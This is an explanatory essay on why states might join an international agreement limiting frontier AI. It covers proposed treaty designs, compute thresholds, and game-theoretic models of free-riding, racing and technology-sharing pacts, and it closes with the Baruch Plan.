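# Benefit-sharing and trade as reasons for states to join an international AI agreement

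## What an international AI agreement asks of states, and why they need a reason to join

An international AI agreement is a treaty or similar arrangement in which states accept common limits or safety rules for advanced AI. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed several designs since 2023. They worry about misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and about AI systems escaping human control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these designs in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found several arguments for going beyond national law. The hardware comes from a global supply chain, so checking compliance requires international cooperation. The harms would also cross borders, and competition could push each state to neglect safety.

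As of December 2026, no binding global agreement limits frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Existing agreements are narrower. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights was the first legally binding treaty on AI. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to set up a body for AI cooperation and governance in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

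Nobody can compel a sovereign state to sign a treaty. The stricter designs for an AI agreement place burdens on the states that sign, and a state may enjoy much of the resulting safety without joining. Designers of agreements therefore look for incentives to offer, and most of those they have found are either a share in AI's benefits or access to trade.

### Two proposed treaties

Most designs start from compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Faster chips complete the same total in less time. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second under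 favourable conditions. At that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

Compute appeals to treaty designers because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because inspectors can find and count chips. But it is a rough proxy for capability, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given level. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models every year. Designers also disagree on where to set the threshold. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

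Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose, AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in several countries, would set the threshold. These institutes or other public bodies would periodically examine models above the threshold during development, with some access to their inner workings as well as their answers. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors could check developers' security and risk management. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to know who their customers are and report compute usage. Governments would verify compliance through customs and financial records, remote monitoring of data centres, and on-site inspections. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and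 colleagues think it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must disclose its code and data beforehand, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. An international technical body may monitor these runs and order a pause. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Many existing models exceed the 10^24 ceiling (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), so the draft separately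 limits their further training to 10^23 FLOP.

The draft would also require any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Members would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitoring of new chips would begin in the factory. Research that advances towards superintelligence, or that would make the agreement harder to verify, would become illegal. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt applications such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

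### What a member gives up

The largest sacrifice is future AI capability. Under the stricter draft, a member keeps today's models but gives up more powerful successors and whatever they would have done for its economy, medicine or armed forces. The leading state also gives up its lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of that advantage among the drawbacks of their plan. Members could also lose benefits they already have. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that if members came to distrust the technical methods for monitoring chips, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let rivals confirm it. The services that ran on those chips would then stop.

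Inspection is a different kind of burden because it can expose a state's secrets. A state has to show its rivals that it has no hidden chips, but some of its chips may be in secret military data centres. Inspectors who look at training code and data may also learn commercial or security secrets. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusion today, though he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties despite deep distrust.

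Compliance would also cost money, because it requires audits, registers, tighter security and moving chips to approved buildings. Much of this cost would fall on companies, which would probably lobby against the agreement, so joining would hurt governments politically at home.

States that join would also give up some autonomy. Finke argues that states will prefer agreements that leave them a plausible way out, because a government's view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Some members would lose more control than others. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other members would be bound by rules that they could discuss, if invited, but not block.

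Whether these burdens are worth accepting depends on what would happen without an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that each pay for monitoring and accept it only if cooperation, after that expense, is still better for them than the race they would otherwise have. Every state that might join faces the same comparison, but states differ greatly in what they would lose and in what they would need to contribute to the agreement.

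### Frontier states, chip suppliers and users

Frontier states host the companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies these states as mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. An agreement requires frontier states to stop or slow their own developers and let others check that they have done so.

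A second group makes the chips or the parts and machines needed to produce them. A few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the specialised memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits. When the United States restricted exports of chip technology to China, it had to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. An agreement needs this group to let monitors into its factories, help track where new chips go, and refuse sales to states outside the agreement. The group mainly stands to lose business. Taiwan also poses a diplomatic problem, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many states do not recognise it. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

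Most other countries mainly use AI that someone else has built. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which leaves about 5% for everyone else. An agreement still needs these user states because restraint at the frontier gives others time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that the next contender would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. User states must therefore not become a refuge for smuggled chips, undeclared data centres or researchers who want to escape the rules. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure might contain a small number of holdouts, but he also notes that the number of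 chips in smaller countries is growing fast.

These states have little frontier AI, so they would mainly be giving up the prospect of building their own, and many already fear dependence on foreign systems. Some have bargaining power through their consumers. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that "middle powers" could admit AI agents to their markets only if the agents meet certain standards.

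### Free-riding

Suppose ten households share a private lane and pay someone to clear the snow. A household that refuses to pay can still use the cleared lane, so each has a reason to free-ride by leaving the bill to its neighbours. Now suppose the paying households also build garages and give keys only to those who contribute to the snow clearing. A garage is an excludable benefit, one that the group can withhold from anyone who doesn't contribute, so a household that wants one has a reason to pay for the clearing.

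A state benefits from other states' restraint whether or not it joins the agreement. If members never build a dangerous system, outsiders are as safe from that system as members are, without having to accept inspectors.

Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties. They call a treaty stable when no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. As *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) recounts, Carraro and Siniscalco in 1993 and Barrett in 1994 showed that a stable treaty will typically have only two or three members unless it comes with additional incentives. This result does not transfer directly to AI, because two states hold about nine-tenths of the compute, and an agreement between them would cover most of what matters at present. But a country that stays out may do more damage with AI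 than with emissions. One country's emissions add a little to the total, whereas a single dangerous model could undo the restraint of everyone else, if the people who fear such models are right.

Fear of AI may not be enough to bring states in, because a government can believe in the danger and still prefer that others bear the burden, particularly if its staying out would change little. Dennis and colleagues add that states with less advanced AI sectors may stay out because they worry about holding back their own industries. Scher and colleagues do expect other countries to sign once they understand the danger, and Finke attributes the acceptance of nuclear inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. But Scher and colleagues also suggest that members could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they keep economic sanctions in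 reserve.

### The kinds of incentive

Scholefield and colleagues distinguish three incentives in the proposals. In joint research and development, members pool money and talent in a common institution, such as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium, which alone would be allowed to build models above a certain size. Benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to widen other countries' access to AI's gains by providing resources such as chips and training, access to models, or money. Trade incentives give members access to one another's markets and restrict commerce with outsiders. In a scheme by Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade more promising than joint research and development.

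In practice, the categories overlap. The draft by Scher and colleagues presumes approval for chip sales between members and denies outsiders the chips that require supervision, which is both a trade rule and a way of sharing a scarce resource. An incentive can discourage free-riding only if its supplier can withhold it. Suppliers can withhold chips and paid access to a model, but not an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone can download its parameters.

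### Benefit-sharing with other aims

Many people who call for benefit-sharing do not have a safety agreement in mind. Dennis and colleagues separate three motives. The first is development, since nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and AI's gains may go mostly to rich countries unless someone works to spread them. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs. The third is geopolitical. A frontier state may share benefits to win allies and markets, to make losing an AI race less harmful so that states have less reason to take risks to avoid it, or to persuade other states to adopt safety standards. Using benefit-sharing as an incentive to join an agreement falls under this third motive. *Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly distinguishes "strategic" sharing, which could make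 agreements possible, from sharing for the sake of global welfare or equality.

Who should receive benefits, and on what terms, can depend on the motive for sharing them. Development aid should go where need is greatest, and there is a good case for continuing it even if the recipient's government declines to sign a treaty. An incentive should go to states whose participation matters, but it gives them no reason to join if they would receive it anyway. Conditions can also directly undermine self-determination, for instance if a recipient must promise not to develop competing models or must use only the provider's cloud services. Dennis and colleagues observe that those who want self-determination see the resulting leverage over recipients as a danger, while those with geopolitical aims may see it as an advantage.

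## Working out what each state must be offered

A state will join an international AI agreement only if it expects to be better off inside than outside. A negotiator can apply this participation condition by estimating what the state would gain and lose by joining. If it would lose more than it would gain, somebody has to offer it the difference.

The difficult part is deciding what counts as a gain from joining. Only the extra safety that a state's own membership brings about should count, along with any excludable benefits. The safety it would enjoy anyway as a free-rider is part of its outside option, meaning what it can get without joining. All numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

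### A state without frontier AI

Suppose a country with no frontier developers is considering membership. It would face inspections and registers and lose the prospect of building its own frontier models, disadvantages it weighs at 10 in total. Its own compliance would make the world slightly safer, which it values at 1. It would also get access to advanced AI, which it values at 6, and avoid trade losses of 5. The benefits total 12 and outweigh the disadvantages, so it joins.

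Now suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good as the models available to members. The country can download it without joining, so the better AI access it would get from membership is worth only 2. Its total gains from joining fall to 8 and it stays out, even though the treaty's terms have not changed. To win it back, the members would have to make joining worth a little over 2 more, perhaps by making inspections lighter or offering chips to run the open-weight model.

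The value for safety is only 1 because it counts only the safety this country gains by signing. If the whole agreement gives the country a safety benefit worth 30, and the main AI powers have already accepted limits, the country gets 29 of that whether or not it signs, so signing adds 1.

How much a state gives up by joining also depends on how hard it is to leave. Finke suggests a notice period of four months, roughly as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. A member could then leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building one. But making it easy for any one member to leave makes the agreement less reassuring to all the others.

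### Why stable agreements tend to be small

What each state must be offered depends on what the others do, so a set of offers has to satisfy all of them at once. The stability test for environmental treaties checks this by requiring that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. D'Aspremont and colleagues devised the test in 1983 for price-fixing cartels, and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applied this kind of reasoning to treaties.

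*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives an example with five identical countries. Each country that cooperates gives up 4 units of payoff and adds 3 to the payoff of every country, including itself. If all five cooperate, each gets 5 × 3 − 4 = 11. If one drops out while the other four cooperate, it gets 4 × 3 = 12.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
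| 5 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The agreement shrinks until it has two members. Neither leaves, because the other would then be giving up 4 to gain 3, so it would leave too and everyone would end with nothing. Each of the three outsiders gets 6 and would get only 5 if it joined, so they stay out. The five countries together gain 22, compared with 55 under full cooperation.

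If the cost of cooperating rises from 4 to 13, all five countries stay in, even though each now gets only 2. If one left, the remaining four would each bear a cost of 13 for a benefit of 12, so they would stop cooperating and the leaver would get nothing. Members stay in an agreement because they expect the others to stop cooperating if they leave. That expectation is realistic when cooperation brings each member only a small net gain, but when the gain is large, the others would carry on without the leaver. Barrett therefore concludes that treaties can hold nearly every country only when there is little to gain from them.

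Real countries are not identical, and *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) cites later work by Barrett and by McGinty in which differences in costs and benefits allow larger stable groups. However, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* reports Pavlova and de Zeeuw's finding that these large groups depend on countries that contribute little, so membership grows while emissions hardly fall. The equivalent in AI would be a treaty with 150 signatories and no frontier developers. Two countries, however, can always sustain cooperation in Barrett's model, because each knows that leaving would end the cooperation. The United States and China may be in something like that position, but a small user state is not.

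Excludable benefits, which only members receive, can change the result. In the five-country example with a cost of 4, a member of any group larger than two gains exactly 1 by leaving, so an excludable benefit worth slightly more than 1 to each member would keep all five in. Payments between members could not do this, because the five have only 55 to divide and each would need 12, or 60 in total, to stay.

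### Minimum participation clauses

Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. This makes refusing less attractive to any state whose ratification decides whether the treaty takes effect. In the five-country example, suppose all five must ratify. A country that refuses then gets nothing, because there is no treaty, instead of the 12 it would have got from the efforts of the other four. It therefore prefers to ratify and get 11.

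But the other four may not keep to the clause. If the fifth country refuses, they could each get 8 by going ahead without it, so they have a strong reason to rewrite the treaty with a lower threshold. The fifth country can foresee this and refuse anyway. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, and suggests that the clauses usually help states coordinate but do little to stop free-riding.

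Coordination is still valuable between rivals who both want to stop but fear stopping alone. If an AI agreement bound neither the United States nor China until both had ratified, each could sign without being the only one held back. The threat to abandon the treaty if one of them refused would also be believable, because the other would hardly want to restrain itself while its main rival raced. The same threat would not be believable against the user state in the first example. If the treaty depended on that state's signature, it would gain the full 30 in safety by signing and would join without any inducement, but nobody would expect the frontier states to give up an agreement because it refused.

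A clause that names the necessary states has another advantage over one that only counts them, because a named state cannot rely on another state to join in its place. In Barrett's model, if countries decide in turn, the first to decide all stay out and leave the last few to join.

### When the leader needs the inducement

A frontier state's alternative to an agreement is a race that it might win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) analyses that choice as part of a proposal for AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries how the chip had been used. The paper sets the value of cooperation at 1. Racing is then worth the value of winning multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the chance of winning. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state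 already in the agreement would break it only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74%.

They treat entering the agreement as the same choice, except that one side may start well ahead. They also treat losing the race as no better than catastrophe, but admit that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. The following example therefore values losing at 0.2 and catastrophe at 0, while cooperation is worth 1 to each side and winning is worth 2. A race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it doesn't, the leader has an 80% chance of winning.

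- The leader expects 0.7 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 1.148 from a race, so it refuses an agreement worth 1.
- Its rival expects 0.7 × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.392, so it accepts.

The leader needs at least another 0.148 to join. The rival gains 0.608 from the agreement, so it could give up that much and still be better off. A bargain is therefore possible, but as Aarne and Petrie point out, the state that is behind has to make the concessions. It might accept a smaller share of the permitted compute. In most discussions of benefit-sharing, the leader is the one giving things away, and it may indeed have to supply user states with chips and models. If doing so reduces the leader's gain by 0.1, the concession it needs from its rival rises to 0.248.

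The result is sensitive to the danger of racing. This table changes only the chance of catastrophe:

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Leader expects from racing | Rival expects from racing | Does the leader join an agreement worth 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.476 | 0.504 | No |
| 30% | 1.148 | 0.392 | No |
| 40% | 0.984 | 0.336 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.820 | 0.280 | Yes |

The leader changes its mind at about 39%, so evidence that racing is dangerous could replace a concession if the leader's government believes it.

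*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds cases in which the state that is behind is the reluctant one. In its model, states either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make development as safe as possible. One case is a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, in which the leader has the same 80% chance of winning. By the paper's formulas, the leader prefers a joint pause to racing ahead of a paused rival once the harm from losing control of AI reaches about 4% of the value of winning. The rival prefers the joint pause only when that harm is more than three times the value of winning.

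The two models differ in whether the leader keeps its lead. Aarne and Petrie assume an equal agreement, which gives each side 1 and so removes the leader's advantage. In the pause that Roussel and colleagues describe, both sides slow down and the leader is still the likely winner, so it has little to lose. A negotiator would have to know whether the draft agreement preserves the lead before deciding who needs compensation.

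The models also differ on whether making defeat less severe helps secure an agreement. Suppose the winner of a race could be trusted to share its gains with the loser, so that losing is worth 0.6 instead of 0.2. In the example above, the rival's expected payoff from racing rises from 0.392 to 0.616 and the leader's from 1.148 to 1.204, so racing becomes more attractive to both. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain, but in their model somebody still wins after a pause, so sharing makes pausing more attractive too. If an agreement ends the race, a promise to share gains with every state, whether or not it joins, makes staying out more attractive.

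The gain from cooperating must also cover the cost of monitoring. In the baseline example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race 1.0. The difference of 1.5 comes from lower risk (0.9) and lower development costs (0.6), and it is the most that either country will spend on monitoring. At the start, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each about 0.86, so both join. But chips accumulate during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster and inspectors would have to detect it sooner. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring would cost the full 1.5.

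### Trading one technology for another

A leader can also offer technology to its rival. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models such a pact. The pact takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology.

Two states do research on AI, and one is ahead by some number of discoveries. In each round, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may yield a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI. That ends the race, rewards the state that gets there first and harms the other. The pact has four terms:

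1. The laggard stops its research, and with it gives up the chance to reach transformative AI first.
2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap between the two stays the same.
3. If the laggard resumes research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, the pact ends for good and the states go back to behaving as they would without one.
4. The leader keeps the last discovery, the one that produces transformative AI.

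The laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for research, and the leader gets a guarantee of finishing first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting.

Whether this is enough depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, the pact holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing because it is likely to win anyway. They call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when everyday AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. When those advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a pact. And if accidents are harmful enough, the leader will keep sharing however far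 ahead it is, to prevent the laggard from causing any.

Making defeat less harmful can also cause an agreement to lose support. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 per round and kept everything else the same, the pact failed at every gap between the leader and the laggard. The laggard was content to come second, and the leader no longer feared a race enough to make concessions to avoid one.

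Sharing technology with the laggard can work where paying it money fails, though in other cases money works and technology does not. If the laggard stops research and receives only money, the gap widens until the leader is so far ahead that it can stop paying without setting off a race. The laggard would expect this and resume research just before then. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

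*The IAEA Solution* also finds that such pacts do not need perfect monitoring. Some survive even if the laggard can do research in secret, because the cost of that research and the risk that an accident will expose it outweigh the laggard's chance of winning. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed timetable for sharing them. That arrangement is fragile because a leader that has been unlucky in its research may have nothing to share, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating.

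This shows that a bargain is possible in principle, but not how to reach one. The model measures gaps in discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries make up the American lead of about seven months. A negotiator therefore cannot use the model to tell whether the United States is one, two or ten discoveries ahead of China.

### How sharing can provoke a race

The Goldilocks effect implies that a leader can share too much. If a leader two discoveries ahead hands over an extra one, the gap falls to one and the laggard now prefers to race, because the gift has improved its outside option. The pact therefore releases technology at the pace of the leader's own progress. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level.

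Catching up can also affect how carefully states behave. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another preliminary paper, model a leader and a laggard that must each decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up, so helping it catch up increases the danger for everyone. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it will gamble on an unsafe version while it is behind, because that is its only chance of winning. Catching up then reduces the danger. They compare this to a running race, in which the runner most likely to cut a corner is one who is behind but still has a chance of winning.

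Even sharing safety techniques can increase the overall risk, because a state that learns how to make a dangerous system somewhat safer may decide to use it when it would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues find that past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the overall risk. That level is lower between bitter enemies, who would be using the dangerous versions anyway. The case for giving safety knowledge to a rival may therefore be strongest when relations are worst, though a government would also find it hardest to defend doing so then.

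### Companies, elections and hidden costs

These models treat a state as a single player with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that "nested games" go on inside each country. For example, an American president, who faces an election every four years, may turn down an agreement whose benefits would take ten years to arrive. Stafford and Trager count companies' research as the state's own if the state can control who has access to it. They do not model a company that lobbies against the agreement or publishes research that the agreement was supposed to ration.

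In the first example, the country gained 12 and lost 10, but the gains and losses may fall on different people. If exporters received the 5 in avoided trade losses while a few data-centre companies bore most of the 10, the companies would have more reason to oppose the agreement than the exporters would have to support it. The country's parliament could then reject an offer that satisfies the participation condition for the country as a whole. Negotiators might have to direct part of the offer to the losers, even though this adds nothing to the national total.

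Most of the models also have only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a stable pause. Some downsides of an agreement are hard to quantify. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes the financial cost of monitoring but leaves out the damage to a country's security when inspectors see its secrets, which could be larger for a military power.

Finally, negotiators do not know how large each state's shortfall is. Governments do know, but a state that expects others to make up its shortfall will exaggerate it. If joining costs it 10, it may well claim that joining costs it 14.

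## Choosing between joint research, shared benefits and trade

Once negotiators know roughly what a state would lose by joining, they must decide what to offer it. Scholefield and colleagues rank benefit-sharing and trade above joint research as "the most promising" incentives, but only in half a sentence of their conclusion and without giving an argument. Elsewhere they note that shared technology could attract states without frontier AI, that frontier states might win customers by sharing it, and that treaties about trade and finance have a better record than others. They offer less support for joint research, and their proposed treaty gives an international research institute no exemption from its rules. A fuller case for the ranking has to come from the details of the proposals and from experience with earlier treaties.

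### What the proposals offer

Joint laboratories are more popular with designers than the ranking suggests. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single, highly secure laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on training models above 10^24 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues describe two similar plans. Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban any model above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would give an international laboratory the models that pose more than a "tolerable" risk, and ban those with an unacceptable risk until adequate controls exist.

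These laboratories are mainly safety measures, since they would move the most dangerous work to a place that members can watch. Their appeal to prospective members is mostly a useful side effect.

Other proposals put more weight on access. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy or develop advanced models and supply them to countries that lack them. They suggest, more speculatively, that access could reward countries for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Countries might also refuse AI imports from states that an international body had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from states without aviation certification.

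Some treaty drafts barely treat benefits as an incentive. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) covers them in one sentence, Article VII, in which members agree to work in good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI globally. These benefits would not depend on signing, so they give states no reason to join.

| Proposal | Offer | Kind of incentive |
|---|---|---|
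| Trager and colleagues | Certified states can trade AI products with one another and must restrict that trade with others | Trade |
| Ho and colleagues | Access to advanced models, perhaps only for countries that accept common rules; possible import limits on uncertified countries | Benefit-sharing and trade |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | A say in the only laboratory above 10^24 FLOP and a share of its results; no AI chips for outsiders or rule-breakers | Joint research, benefit-sharing and trade |
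| TAISC | A joint laboratory for models above 10^23 FLOP | Joint research |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A joint laboratory for riskier models; sharing global benefits as a treaty aim | Joint research and benefit-sharing |
| Miotti, Article VII | Good-faith cooperation to spread benefits worldwide | Benefit-sharing without conditions |
| Scher and colleagues | Security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses; no supervised chips for outsiders; sanctions if necessary | Benefit-sharing and trade |

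Villalobos and Maas, who favour a broad treaty that later protocols would fill in, also suggest market access and benefit-sharing. Designers therefore agree fairly widely that members should get some of AI's benefits, but not on whether members should build advanced AI together.

### The case for a joint laboratory

Most states cannot afford to develop frontier AI alone, but they could take part in developing it by pooling their money and researchers. States already do this in physics at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France.

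Members would also get some control, which a shipment of chips doesn't provide. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that states with little part in a technology race could influence the direction of AI through the consortium. This should appeal particularly to governments that want technological self-determination.

A joint laboratory could also help with enforcement. Wasil and colleagues, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argue that joint research may attract technical experts to the institutions that oversee an agreement. Inspectors need to understand training code well enough to spot a forbidden method. People with that knowledge can get jobs building models, and many would probably find inspection alone dull.

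Joint research might persuade even a frontier state to join. In the earlier example of a leader and its rival, the leader expected 1.148 from a race, so it refused an agreement that only limited AI and was worth 1. If the agreement included a joint laboratory that could eventually give its members safe advanced AI, it might be worth 1.2 to each side, and both would join.

The theoretical case comes from environmental economics, where Carraro and Siniscalco showed in 1997 that research cooperation can stabilise an environmental agreement if only members receive the results. The results are then an excludable benefit, which a country loses if it leaves.

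Suppose the five countries in Barrett's example, each of which gives up 4 to cooperate, also set up a laboratory that costs each member 1 and produces results worth 3 to each. If all five cooperate, each now gets 11 + 3 − 1 = 13. A country that leaves gets 12 from the efforts of the other four and no research results, so it prefers to stay. Without the laboratory, it would leave, because staying would give it only 11.

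### Why a laboratory makes a weak incentive

The states that an agreement needs most would gain the least from a joint laboratory. In the example of the leader and its rival, the rival gains 0.808 by joining the laboratory instead of racing, while the leader gains only 0.052. The leader would refuse to join if the laboratory itself had more than about a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. A real leader would also contribute the most, since it has the best models and researchers, and it would give up the chance to finish first. In Stafford and Trager's pact, by contrast, the leader kept the final discovery for itself.

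The leader's companies might lose even more. Their main business is training advanced models, and MAGIC would make it illegal for them to do this outside the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether such a ban is politically feasible.

Research results are also hard to keep from outsiders. If countries outside the five-country agreement could obtain half the value of the laboratory's results, a country that left would get 12 + 1.5 = 13.5, compared with 13 if it stayed. The laboratory gives members enough reason to stay only if less than a third of its value leaks. Discoveries can leak through publications, departing staff or theft, and Ho and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to imitate a model by studying its answers. Members also can't take back what a departing state has already learned.

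Hausenloy and colleagues would guard against leaks with isolated computers, background checks and monitoring of scientists' lives. Staff who disclosed secrets could go to prison, and those who left would be barred from similar projects. These terms might deter the experts the laboratory is meant to attract. Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that admitting many countries makes secrets harder to keep, and suggest that many states could join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then have little say in that research but would receive some of its results, which amounts to benefit-sharing.

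Some results would also be difficult to withhold from countries that had not signed. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium's first results to be scientific advances, perhaps including a cure for cancer, which it could give to every member cheaply. But members could hardly deny a cancer cure to patients in other countries.

A more serious worry is that the laboratory would advance the capabilities that the agreement is meant to restrain. MAGIC's scientists might look for ways to get the same performance from smaller and more understandable systems. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that somebody could use those methods to make the largest existing models much more powerful. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. That is sensible, but it means a state deciding whether to join cannot know how much of the research it would receive.

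Exempting the laboratory would weaken the limits in other ways. The limits exist because nobody, including international staff, yet knows how to make more powerful models safe. Scher and colleagues make this argument against relying on regulators or international bodies. They mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for later lifting the limits they propose. An exempt laboratory would also keep a large stock of chips and trained people in one place, which would give whichever state controlled the site a head start if the agreement collapsed.

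MAGIC would partly address this by first trying to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and stopping if it could not. This would lower the risk, but members would have to accept the limits at once in return for results that might take decades or never come.

Finally, many states could not make much use of the results. Ho and colleagues warn that the obstacles go well beyond access to AI and include shortages of education, infrastructure and local businesses that can build on the technology. These shortages limit the value of shared models as well as joint research. However, benefit-sharing can work around them by providing training, electricity or money, while a frontier laboratory mainly produces frontier AI.

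### The Baruch Plan

After the atomic bombing of Japan in 1945, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear technology under international ownership (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by a group under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, published a detailed plan in March 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run the plants that could produce material for bombs. States could carry out less dangerous work under licence.

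Ownership was meant to make cheating easier to detect. If no state could legally run such a plant, discovering one would prove a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also do research so that its staff knew enough to recognise new threats. Wasil and colleagues make a similar argument about attracting experts to AI institutions. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, so it could work only if the Americans and Soviets cooperated.

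Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a modified version in June 1946. He added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union responded within days with a plan to ban nuclear weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. Under Baruch's version, the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors and give up their bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch plan* calls the American commitment to disarm eventually a "pinky promise". The American government had lost hope in the talks by the middle of 1946, and the talks had effectively failed by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the commission was dissolved in 1952.

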